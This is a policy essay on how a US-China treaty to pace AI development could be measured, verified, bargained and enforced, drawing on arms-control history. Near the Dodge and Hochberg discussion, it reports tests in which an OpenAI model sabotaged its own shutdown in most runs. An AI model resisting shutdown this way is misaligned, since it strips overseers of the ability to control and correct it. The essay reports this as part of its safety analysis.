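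The best evidence on whether inspectors could measure how much AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR, a research group that evaluates frontier AI. It studied the question at Anthropic, with the company's cooperation and a high level of access. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it. To avoid helping other developers, Anthropic also removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. If cooperating researchers from the same country were unsure how much AI was accelerating the work, rival governments could hardly write a precise limit on that acceleration into a treaty.

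Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three better measures that might help: how much of AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute among different kinds of work. Compute allocation is probably the most useful for a treaty, since inspectors could check it with the same accounts they use for training runs. The share of research that AI performs depends on how one counts. If a person chooses an experiment and AI agents write the code, run it and analyse the results, a company could describe the work as mostly human or mostly automated.

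Inspectors can also get information from people, through interviews and whistleblower programmes. Scher and Thiergart expect these to be effective because they have strong precedents and can test almost any claim, from how a company trained a model to how many chips a factory made. Governments could start using them at once. Suppose 200 people know about a secret project, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it that year is 87%. If fear of punishment reduces each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance of at least one report falls to 18%. California already protects employees who report a catastrophic danger, and a federal whistleblower bill has been before Congress since May 2025. A Chinese engineer who revealed a state programme to American inspectors would run a much greater risk, so this method would probably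 reveal more about the United States than about China.

AI agents could also become a safeguard as they take over more of the work. Scher and Thiergart suggest training models to refuse tasks that would violate an international agreement. They think a few years of research could probably make this work for 2024 models, but that it might be extremely hard for much more capable ones, since it amounts to the general problem of making AI do what its makers intend.

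### Testing the models

Evaluators often measure a model's capability by the length of the software tasks it can complete, based on how long people take to do the same tasks. IFP estimates that this length doubles roughly every seven months. At that rate, a model that can do a day's work is followed 16 months later by one that can do a week's work. Tests whose longest task takes a day can't distinguish between the two models, and it takes time to write longer tasks and pay skilled people to attempt them for comparison. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

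Different tests can give conflicting results on whether AI progress has sped up. In August 2026, according to IFP, Anthropic's measurements suggested that its latest models had started a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent acceleration. A treaty that tied consequences to such a trend would have to name the test in advance, and governments would argue over the choice.

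A foreign inspector also has to know that the model being tested is the one in use. Some chips can already create a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that runs only code both sides have approved. The inspector sees the test results, the developer keeps its model secret, and the chip confirms that the tested parameters match those in use. Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions of this soon, but doubted that existing chips could withstand an attack by a major state. IFP wants Congress to give the US government's AI testing centre at least $84 million a year, and earlier proposed a staff of 184. That budget is for understanding AI in general and wouldn't pay for inspections abroad.

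Test results also come late. If a secret model exceeded an agreed limit, its developer might use it for months to help design a successor before an inspector examined it.

### The dispute over perplexity

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI companies compare their models by how well they predict text. This measure would give earlier warning than tests and follow capability more closely than chip counts. His essay, published on 22 November, included measurements that companies usually keep secret.

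Log-perplexity is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each fragment of text that actually came next, averaged over the whole text. A lower figure means better prediction. With natural logarithms, a model that gave every correct fragment a probability of one half would score 0.69. On OpenAI's test text, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be. He proposed "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until they had reached an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

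Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to OpenAI's log-perplexity figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February. At the newer rate, going from 0.76 to 0.70 takes less than five months, compared with almost three years at the older rate. The models were tested on OpenAI's own code, so the figures may overstate or understate how fast the models are improving at other things. Still, the figures suggest that negotiators would have little time to agree on a limit before somebody crossed it.

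On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made a broader proposal that all leading AI companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, with proof of adequate safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improved (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Such limits need a measure, and Pachocki had proposed one eight days earlier.

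Anthropic replied to Pachocki on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, published Anthropic's own curve and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss (another name for log-perplexity) an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after the text-prediction stage. But he argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and that a complete set of rules would have to make up for them. Loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from attempting tasks. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, picks out two of Anthropic's concerns. A limit on the text-prediction stage would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and companies could use the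 time to find better ways to train models.

A limit on loss could miss large gains in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general scale of capability, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, as Lorica points out. Pachocki had listed advances outside the text-prediction stage among the weaknesses of his proposal, and noted that letting a model reason at length before it answers doesn't change its perplexity.

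Perplexity figures from different companies are also hard to compare. Companies cut text into fragments of different sizes, and Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic uses many more fragments per word than OpenAI does. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000, a company that cuts the passage into 1,250 fragments reports a loss of 0.80 per fragment, and one that cuts it into 1,600 reports 0.63. Only the second appears to have crossed a limit of 0.70. Dividing by the number of letters instead of fragments would remove this difference. Deliberate manipulation is harder to rule out, because a developer might make a capable model look worse than it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, call perplexity "gameable" for this reason.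 They think competent auditors with access to the training methods and data would notice gross manipulation, although some cases could be unclear even to them. Such access seems more likely between an American company and an American auditor than between the American and Chinese governments.

Larsen and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project share Anthropic's concern about better training methods. While a perplexity limit holds, researchers can keep discovering methods that nobody may yet use in full. If required computation halves every year, after two years a company that broke the limit could get four times as much from the same chips. Chips accumulate in a similar way during Gan's pause, and the remedy is similar too. Larsen and his colleagues would limit research on training methods as well as the models, which brings back the problem of observing research. They also think existing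 models might be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build stronger systems despite the limit. They still favour Pachocki's proposal because it would slow development somewhat and create a standard that the companies could improve.

A limit on perplexity would have the same weakness as the 1972 limit on launchers, which rewarded each side for putting more warheads on every missile. Companies would have an incentive to add more reinforcement learning to every model. Negotiators eventually dealt with the warhead problem through counting rules. The START treaty of 1991 assigned each type of missile a number of warheads, and inspectors could check that the missiles carried no more than that. An AI treaty could rate each model by the most capability that anyone has yet obtained from a model with the same perplexity, and inspectors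 could test some models to check the rating. The number of warheads stayed within known bounds because a missile can lift only so much weight, but nobody knows how much capability reinforcement learning can add, so a model's rating could be out of date within months.

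## Agreements between a leader and a follower

Once two governments have chosen something to limit, they have to agree on how much of it each may have. Equal limits suit equal rivals, but the United States leads China in AI. Under a treaty, either the United States would have to give up a lead it wants to keep, or China would have to accept second place. Some American analysts conclude that a treaty has to wait until China stops believing it can win.

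### The parity argument

Chris McGuire was the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia and later led AI policy towards China at the National Security Council. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, which appeared during Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, he argues roughly as follows:

1. Two rivals have limited strategic weapons only when they were at overall parity, or after one of them had decided that it could not win and would do better to lock in its disadvantage.
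2. Neither condition holds for AI. American laboratories are six months to a year ahead, and China still believes it can pass them.
3. Both governments care about reducing the risks of AI, but they care more about leading, so neither will trade away its chance to lead.
4. The United States should therefore widen its lead until China concludes that it can't catch up and had better make a deal soon.

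The first premise allows two routes to a treaty, but the conclusion takes only one. If parity also makes treaties possible, the United States could get one by letting China catch up. McGuire considers this in an earlier article, *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, and rejects it because American security would then depend on China's good faith. That worry is reasonable, but it comes from wanting to keep the lead, not from the history of arms control. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, thought the same narrowing gap made collaboration the rational American response.

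McGuire thinks that tightening export controls to close the loopholes through which Chinese firms buy, rent and smuggle American chips could extend the American lead over China in AI from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. He argues that if China feared American AI and saw the gap growing, it would welcome even modest limits on the United States. China would have little leverage in the talks, but McGuire expects it to comply with an agreement, because superior American models would help detect and punish violations.

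### Equal ceilings and unequal cuts

The treaties on long-range nuclear weapons mostly fit the first premise. SALT II (1979), START (1991) and New START (2010) each set the same ceilings for both sides. SALT I, the 1972 freeze on launchers, set unequal ones, leaving the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based missiles and the United States with 1,054. McGuire still counts it as a treaty between equals because it did not limit the number of warheads per missile, an area where the United States was well ahead.

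That reading is fair, but it means that "overall parity" depends on adding up unlike advantages. START is also a loose fit for the idea, because the two sides were equal in nuclear weapons and in little else. The Soviet Union signed it in July 1991 and had ceased to exist by the end of the year. The parity that mattered was in whatever the treaty limited. With AI, the American and Chinese governments might not even agree on what to compare. The United States has more chips and the best models, while China has overtaken it in AI research citations, patents and the rollout of robotics, according to Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026). A bargain like that of 1972, in which each side kept a different advantage, may be easier to reach than agreement on a single measure of equality.

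The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is a harder case for McGuire. He points out that it bound both sides identically and that both had already collected a great deal of test data. But the United States was far ahead in long-range missiles at the time, and the Soviet Union kept building and drew roughly level within a decade. The Soviet Union could sign because the treaty still allowed underground testing, which let it go on developing warheads. A follower that still hopes to win can evidently accept a limit that leaves it a way to catch up.

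McGuire's earlier article gives the Cuban Missile Crisis as another reason for the 1963 treaty. The crisis, nine months before the treaty, frightened both governments into taking the danger seriously. Chinese leaders have had no comparable experience. An AI disaster might give them one, but McGuire doesn't want to wait for that.

McGuire's best example is the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union eliminated 1,846 missiles and 825 launchers, while the United States eliminated 846 missiles and 283 launchers. The treaty also did not limit missiles carried by ships and aircraft, in which the United States was stronger. According to McGuire, Mikhail Gorbachev accepted these terms because he had concluded that the Soviet Union could no longer afford the arms race.

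The number of missiles each side gave up makes the bargain look worse for Moscow than it was. Both sides ended with none of the banned missiles. The American ones had been in Western Europe and could reach Soviet territory within minutes, while the Soviet ones could not reach most of the United States. Gorbachev gave up more than two missiles for every American one, and in return he removed a direct threat to his country. So the treaty is an example of a declining power accepting a disadvantage, but it was also a fairly ordinary trade in which the two sides gave up different things.

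The timing is less encouraging for a strategy of pressure. NATO decided in 1979 to deploy the American missiles while offering to negotiate. When the first ones arrived in late 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks. The two sides signed the treaty four years later, after Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power, which nobody could have counted on in 1979. If AI is as close to a dangerous threshold as the advocates of pacing believe, the United States may not have eight years to wait for a similar change of leadership in China.

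### The naval ratio of 1922

McGuire's list contains only agreements between Washington and Moscow. The earlier Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 openly set unequal limits for rivals. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of five to three.

Japan had asked for a ratio of ten to seven. Its naval planners believed that an attacking fleet had to be 1.5 times as strong as the defender's. At ten to seven, the American fleet would be 1.43 times as strong as Japan's, just too weak to attack. At ten to six, it would be 1.67 times as strong. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams and knew that Japan would accept ten to six, so the American negotiators held firm.

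The United States and Britain gave Japan a geographical advantage in return for accepting a worse naval ratio. They agreed not to fortify new bases in much of the western Pacific, including Guam and the Philippines, and without such bases the American fleet could not bring its full strength to bear near Japan. The United States also scrapped battleships it was already building.

The treaty partly supports McGuire. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, judged that Japan could not afford to outbuild the United States. But Japan had hardly abandoned the competition, since the treaty left it the strongest power in its own waters. Britain's case is stranger, because it had long had the world's largest navy and gave up that lead by accepting equality with the United States. However, the two countries were not enemies, and Britain was also short of money.

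Many Japanese naval officers never accepted the ratio. The treaty covered only the largest ships, so the navies competed in cruisers. When a second treaty extended the limits to cruisers in 1930, the opposition in Japan grew. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

An unequal treaty had lasted nearly fifteen years by then, more than enough time for an AI agreement meant to allow a few years of safety research. But the inequality in AI would be much steeper. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of how the world's AI compute is distributed, a freeze would fix a ratio of about ten to 1.4. Negotiators would have to offer China a great deal of compensation to make that ratio acceptable.

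### What Beijing says it wants

Chinese officials talk about equal standing far more than about speed. In July 2026 Xi announced a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization and called for a "just and equitable" system of governance (People's Daily, *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body*, 2026). In August a foreign ministry spokesperson opposed "camp-based confrontation" when asked about a reported American plan to stop partner countries from joining rival initiatives (Xinhua, *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI*, 2026). In September another spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, named the United Nations as the main channel and offered Washington continued dialogue based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity" (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

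The official reaction to the calls for a slowdown was hostile. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Guo described the American debate as "fear-mongering" and that Trump had rejected the idea too. The commerce ministry treated Amodei's September essay as proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports the objection by Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, that Amodei wants China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes experts who think both sides of the American debate want to contain China.

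These are public statements, some in state media, from a government that is also bargaining, so they don't establish what Beijing would accept in private. But they fit other evidence. The article *MAD problem* cites Tong Zhao, an arms control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, who finds Chinese strategists generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior side. It also reports that, according to people familiar with the 2024 talks in Geneva, the Chinese delegation refused to discuss AI safety unless the United States first lifted its chip controls. McGuire reports that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and think Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet decline.

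That last point weakens his proposal. The INF Treaty is his clearest example of a weaker side coming to terms, and Chinese strategists have studied such concessions as a mistake to avoid. A wider gap might make Beijing more desperate instead of more willing to agree, and it would increase the danger of preventive sabotage. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes an argument that China would act because it expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. That prediction is uncertain, but McGuire wants Chinese leaders to hold an uncomfortably similar expectation.

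### Chips and trade as pressure

A strategy of widening the lead also requires Washington to stick to it. According to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, the Biden administration kept tightening chip controls to create as wide a lead as possible. The Trump administration argued that this would hand China's market to Huawei once Huawei had a competitive chip. In August 2025 it allowed Nvidia and AMD to resume selling advanced AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue, and by December it had approved a more capable chip (Bauerle Danzman 2026, *A Strategy of Extraction*). Even after the rules were tightened in November 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described American policy that December as divided between deal-making and strict enforcement, with a middle path more likely than either. The Chinese government therefore has little reason to decide that the race is lost,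 since the next trade negotiation might reopen the supply of chips.

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), agree with McGuire that Beijing won't accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently second. But they conclude that the deal has to be mutual, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get it. This threat would make refusing to stop more damaging for China, whereas McGuire would lower China's hopes of winning the race.

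The threat would have to be larger the more a government preferred to race. In the earlier example of deadlock, racing was worth 2.65 and a mutual pause 2.5, so any penalty for refusal worth more than 0.15 would change the decision. Persuading a government that expected to win outright would take a much larger penalty. Carrying out the threat would also hurt the United States, and China can retaliate, for instance by withholding the rare earths it refines for much of the world's industry. The threat won't work if Beijing doubts that Washington would accept that damage.

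After China signs, the threat of trade restrictions would also have to deter cheating. It would do so only if the United States would restrict trade again after a violation. American companies that had just recovered their Chinese customers would lobby against that. Linking trade to an AI agreement would be easy, since the two governments held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade talks.

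### Technology in return for restraint

In Stafford and Trager's model, the follower agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology, and in return the leader shares some of its other discoveries. Both then advance at the same expected rate as before with less effort, because they no longer repeat each other's work. The leader has also already tested the technology it shares, which means fewer accidents.

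Sharing knowledge keeps the follower close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to share. Payments wouldn't work, because the follower would expect regular ones to stop and could take a lump sum and keep racing. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader might hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule. They find that such bargains can hold even when monitoring is imperfect. For example, a leader that hides a discovery usually has to give up selling products based on it.

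Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards for coming first are high, a leader and a follower can reach a deal only if the gap between them is neither very small nor very large. A follower that is very close has too good a chance of winning to stop, and one that is very far behind can't threaten the leader with anything, so the leader needn't share. McGuire's plan could therefore prevent a deal if it succeeds too well, because a United States two years ahead might see no need to offer China anything.

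Stafford and Trager's precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to build any and received help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could have built nuclear weapons and only nine have. Stafford and Trager think the offer of civilian help influenced countries such as Egypt and Ukraine, though they acknowledge that American promises of protection mattered too. China fits their argument less well, since it tested a bomb in 1964 and joined the treaty only in 1992, when its arsenal was secure.

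In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) draw the opposite lesson from the nuclear record, that sharing civilian technology can help others build weapons. Technology and trained people from Atoms for Peace, the American programme that spread civilian nuclear knowledge from the 1950s, sometimes ended up in weapons programmes. The risk is greater with AI, because reactor fuel needs further enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, while a better training method improves both medical and military models. Sharing methods would also help China overtake a paused United States sooner.

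### Asking for less, or for nothing

Dodge and Hochberg oppose a treaty. They argue that China favours AI arms control because it would gain an unfair advantage in two ways. American courts would make American companies obey the rules, while the Communist Party could let Chinese companies ignore them. China is also behind, so it gains whenever the leader slows down. They consider verification almost impossible, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign, and inspectors would have nothing to count. They propose instead to deny China chips, chipmaking tools and talent, and to develop AI as fast as possible.

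The legal asymmetry is real, and other critics raised it about the Soviet Union. The rest of the case is weaker. Beijing rejected the calls for a slowdown, and McGuire, who knows the Chinese negotiators, finds them deeply suspicious of the whole idea. This seems inconsistent with Dodge and Hochberg's belief that China is eager for arms control, though the two accounts could both be true if China wants rules that slow only the United States. The claim about verification applies to the uses of a model, but much less well to the chips that train it. Dodge and Hochberg expect their policy to track chips through smugglers, middlemen and cloud companies, even though they cite cases in which all three evaded the existing controls. A government that could track chips this way could also do much of the counting that a treaty requires, though it would still need access to the chips China makes itself.

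Dodge and Hochberg's historical examples concern enforcement more than detection. Germany's former enemies knew it was violating the Versailles Treaty but lacked the will to respond. That is a good reason to agree on the response to violations before signing a treaty, but not to conclude that a treaty can't work. The article's largest gap is that it doesn't explain why going faster would be safe, given the danger that motivates pacing. Dodge and Hochberg themselves describe tests in which an OpenAI model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and say that models are developing "a mind of their own".

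*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, Brookings Institution, 2026) also opposes an arms control deal for now, but proposes more limited cooperation between the two governments. Their technical experts would meet regularly and exchange methods for testing models, controlling them and keeping them from weapons makers. Neither side would promise anything in return for a promise from the other. MacCarthy and Schonander call this approach "parallel", a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Their model is the 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi each affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Each government already thought this wise for its own reasons, so neither had to bargain over it.

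They would keep export controls and China's access to American models out of the discussion, and would not press China to give up open-weight models. They blame the failure in Geneva partly on the choice of delegates, since the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials.

An exchange of this kind avoids the problem of unequal power because neither side concedes anything. For the same reason, it can't slow a race in which each side would gain by continuing. It could do more if the governments are in a stag hunt and don't know it. If Chinese and American experts found the same dangerous behaviour in their own models, each government would have more reason to think the other was worried too. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that red lines and limits on release might follow once some trust exists. The Center for American Progress, a Washington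 think tank, wanted to move sooner, and urged both governments to use the September dialogue to start discussing how to moderate the speed of development.

### What parity gives and takes away

Parity makes terms easier to agree on, and it also makes them easier to keep. Gan gives both countries the same share of strategic control, but his formulas work with unequal shares as well. Suppose a treaty simply preserves the existing balance, so that the follower's share is the same under the treaty as in a race. With Gan's other baseline numbers, the follower's position is as follows:

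| Follower's share of control | Payoff from complying | Payoff from a mutual race | Chance of detection needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.50 | 1.00 | 32% |
| 40% | 2.14 | 0.76 | 43% |
| 30% | 1.78 | 0.52 | 53% |
| 20% | 1.42 | 0.28 | 61% |

The follower prefers the treaty to a race in every row, so it has a reason to sign. But a successful breakout would give it all of the control, worth 3.2 in total, and breaking out becomes more tempting the less control it has under the treaty. The leader becomes less tempted as its own share grows. With 70% of control, it gets 3.22 by complying and 3.20 by breaking out. An unequal treaty would therefore need stricter inspection of the weaker side, and Beijing would have difficulty describing that as reciprocal.

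Once the follower's share falls below a third, it also can no longer credibly threaten to retaliate. At 30%, racing is worth 0.52 to the follower, while not responding to an American breakout is worth 0.60. A leader that valued control more than Gan assumes could then cheat without fear of retaliation.

A small gap in capability creates the opposite danger, because near-equals have less time to respond to a breakout. By Gan's simple formula, a follower 18 months behind needs about 19 months to catch up with a paused leader, while one a month behind needs less than four months. At Gan's baseline monitoring cost, a leader less than about ten weeks ahead would have too little time to respond even on the first day.

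McGuire's wider lead would thus give the United States longer to respond to cheating, but it would also give China more reason to cheat. Letting China catch up would have the opposite effects. This tradeoff may be avoidable, because a country's stake in a treaty is distinct from its distance from the frontier. China could get more out of an agreement without being able to break out of it faster.

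### Terms that could ease both problems

A treaty could set unequal limits and compensate the side with the lower limit in another way. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty paired an unequal fleet ratio with a ban on new bases, and SALT I offset an advantage in missiles with one in warheads. A treaty that kept the American lead in compute could compensate China with lower tariffs, or with limits on the military uses of AI that China fears most. The United States could also accept more intrusive inspections than it demands of China. Its head start gives it more to hide, and makes a permanent American lead the greater worry for Beijing.

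Sharing benefits with China, the follower, would directly raise its stake in the agreement. Suppose the follower has 30% of control and also receives benefits worth 0.6, which stop if it is caught cheating. It would still receive them while its cheating went undetected, but the risk of losing them lowers the chance of detection needed to deter cheating from 53% to 43%. Raising the follower's share of control to 40% would have the same effect. A trade penalty of the same size for violations would deter cheating equally well, but shared benefits also make the treaty more attractive to sign.

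The best benefits would be those the leader can withdraw and that do little to help a secret training run. Cheap access to finished models in American data centres might qualify, if the operators could prevent Chinese developers from training their own models on the outputs. Advanced chips would be a poor choice, because China could keep them after breaching the agreement and use them to break out. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, go much further and propose that both governments back a single laboratory. The partners would have less reason to worry about who was ahead, but each could learn the other's methods and take them home.

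Introducing limits in stages would let trust and monitoring grow while a breach would still do the other side little harm. The governments could begin by exchanging test results, then admit inspectors to a few data centres, and only later freeze compute or pause training. Staging could also give China a chance to catch up, which the Soviet Union kept in 1963. By Gan's formula, letting the gap shrink from six months to three cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to about eight and raises the monitoring needed from 0.032 to 0.047 findings a month. A treaty could therefore raise China's permitted compute in steps, each taking effect only after the monitors had passed a test showing that they could meet the higher standard.

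China would have to trust the United States not to stop at a stage that suited Washington. An American administration could always say that the monitoring wasn't ready, just as opponents of a test ban could always ask for one more inspection. Before accepting the first limit, Beijing would probably want the treaty to specify the tests and the increase that follows from passing each one.

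## Responses to a breach and rules for leaving

Negotiators also have to settle what happens when one side breaks the agreement. As Iklé warned, the risk of detection won't deter a government that expects no serious consequences. The United States missed most of Japan's violations of the interwar naval limits, and domestic politics kept it from responding effectively to the ones it knew about, according to a history by Robert Kaufman cited in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996).

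They also quote two legal scholars, Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, who argue instead that discovery can deter by itself, because a violator that expects to be discovered also expects to gain less. This is true when the gain depends on secrecy. Missiles hidden to protect them from attack lose much of their value once the enemy knows where they are. But the chips in a secret data centre keep working after a satellite photographs the building, so the violator's lead keeps growing until someone intervenes.

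### Three breaches

The ABM Treaty required each superpower to build its early-warning radars on the edge of its territory, facing outwards, because a radar in the interior could help guide interceptors towards incoming warheads. In July 1983 an American satellite detected a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, which had been under construction for several years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space. But in December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, who worked on arms policy for the Communist Party's Central Committee, wrote in an internal note that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty. George Washington University has since published the note. The Soviets apparently chose the site to save money. A permitted site in the far north would have had brutal weather and no infrastructure, according to Arms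 Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), which draws on a book by two former Soviet experts.

The United States stayed in the ABM Treaty but demanded that the Soviet Union dismantle the radar before the two sides concluded a new strategic weapons treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported that in July 1988 Moscow offered to do this if Washington observed the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years. Five years after the discovery, a Pentagon-led study of "appropriate and proportionate responses" was still unfinished, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. The Soviet Union stopped construction that October and agreed in September 1989 to dismantle the radar unconditionally. Dismantling had only just begun the following May, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

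Britain's draft of the Biological Weapons Convention included verification, but American and Soviet negotiators removed it, according to a history of the Soviet programme from CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland. Around the time the Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972, its leaders decided to use genetic engineering to develop a new generation of biological weapons (Zilinskas 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). An anthrax accident at Sverdlovsk in 1979 made the United States suspicious. The Carter and Reagan administrations protested six or seven times but had no right to inspect, and Moscow accused them of harming the convention.

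The proof came from a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the programme's main institutes. In October 1989 he revealed an effort ten times as large as American or British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The two governments protested privately in May 1990 and offered to settle the matter quietly, because they didn't want to weaken Mikhail Gorbachev. Gorbachev denied everything, though Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, told the official who brought him the draft of the Soviet reply that "none of what is written here is true". Western experts made their first visits in 1991, and Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme in April 1992. Russian negotiators then insisted on settling definitions and procedures before anyone could visit the military sites, and asked for access to American military laboratories abroad in return.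 The talks had collapsed by 1996, and the military institutes are still closed to outsiders.

Russia's 9M729 is a ground-launched cruise missile with a range that the INF Treaty prohibited. Russia probably began developing it in secret by the mid-2000s, according to *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces*. American officials had concerns as early as 2008 but did not start telling Congress until late 2011, according to press reports cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2016). Rose told Congress in *Statement of The Honorable Frank A. Rose* (2017) that more than a year of senior-level talks had failed to make Russia acknowledge the missile. The United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty in July 2014 but did not release the missile's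 Russian name until late 2017, according to a later edition of the Congressional Research Service report. Russia had completed the missile's flight tests by 2015 and later deployed it. President Trump decided in October 2018 to leave the treaty, which ended in August 2019.

| | Krasnoyarsk radar | Soviet biological weapons | 9M729 missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach began | About 1979 | About 1972 | Probably by the mid-2000s |
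| Other side found it | July 1983 | October 1989, after suspicions from 1979 | Concerns from 2008 |
| Main response | No new strategic arms treaty until the radar went | Private protests, then visits | Private talks, public accusation, withdrawal |
| Outcome | Moscow agreed to dismantle it, September 1989 | Yeltsin ordered an end, April 1992 | Russia kept the missile and the treaty ended, August 2019 |
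| Time from finding to outcome | 74 months | 30 months | About 11 years |

Even 30 months is two and a half times the 12 months that Gan's leader has at the start of an AI pause, and more than five times the 5.7 months it has after two years. The private talks about the Russian missile lasted over a year before the public accusation, so they would have used up all 12 months.

The comparison is a little unfair, because governments can move faster when they have to. The United States could wait over Krasnoyarsk because the radar was unfinished and would have been easy to destroy in a war. But Britain and the United States held back over biological weapons because they had other business with Gorbachev, and an American president who suspected a secret Chinese training run would also have other business with China. The unfinished Pentagon study is an example of a delay that governments could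 avoid by deciding how to respond to a breach before they discover one.

### What a good compliance record proves

States comply with most of their treaties and seldom punish each other for breaches. Downs and colleagues think some scholars have misread this as evidence that punishment matters little. They illustrate this with a school board member who finds that the orchestras in her district make no more mistakes than those in a rival district, although cutbacks have reduced their rehearsals by 75%. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, without noticing that her orchestras now play easier pieces. Governments similarly choose which agreements to attempt, and they rarely spend years negotiating ones that they expect their rivals to break.

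The depth of cooperation is how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In the paper's model, two countries with tariffs of 100% agree to cut them, and each punishes a violation by raising its tariffs again for a time. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Two periods of punishment are enough to deter cheating on a cut of 5%, but even permanent punishment can't deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%.

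The record of arms control fits this fairly well. SALT I and SALT II demanded little restraint, since the first froze land-based launchers at roughly their existing numbers and the second left room for the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50% to 70%. The naval treaty of 1922 was far more ambitious and had the most compliance problems. The United States converted two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons, although the limit was 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20%. Another of the paper's examples, the battleship *Yamato*, doesn't count, because Japan began building it after the limits had lapsed. The INF Treaty and START are harder to explain, since both required deep cuts and neither provided for punishment. Downs and colleagues suspect that these treaties demanded less restraint than they appear to, because the Soviet system that would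 have built the extra weapons was disappearing.

By this measure, an AI pause would be a very deep agreement, and it would get deeper every month because each side would otherwise have kept advancing. The good compliance record of SALT I is therefore weak evidence that two governments would keep to a pause.

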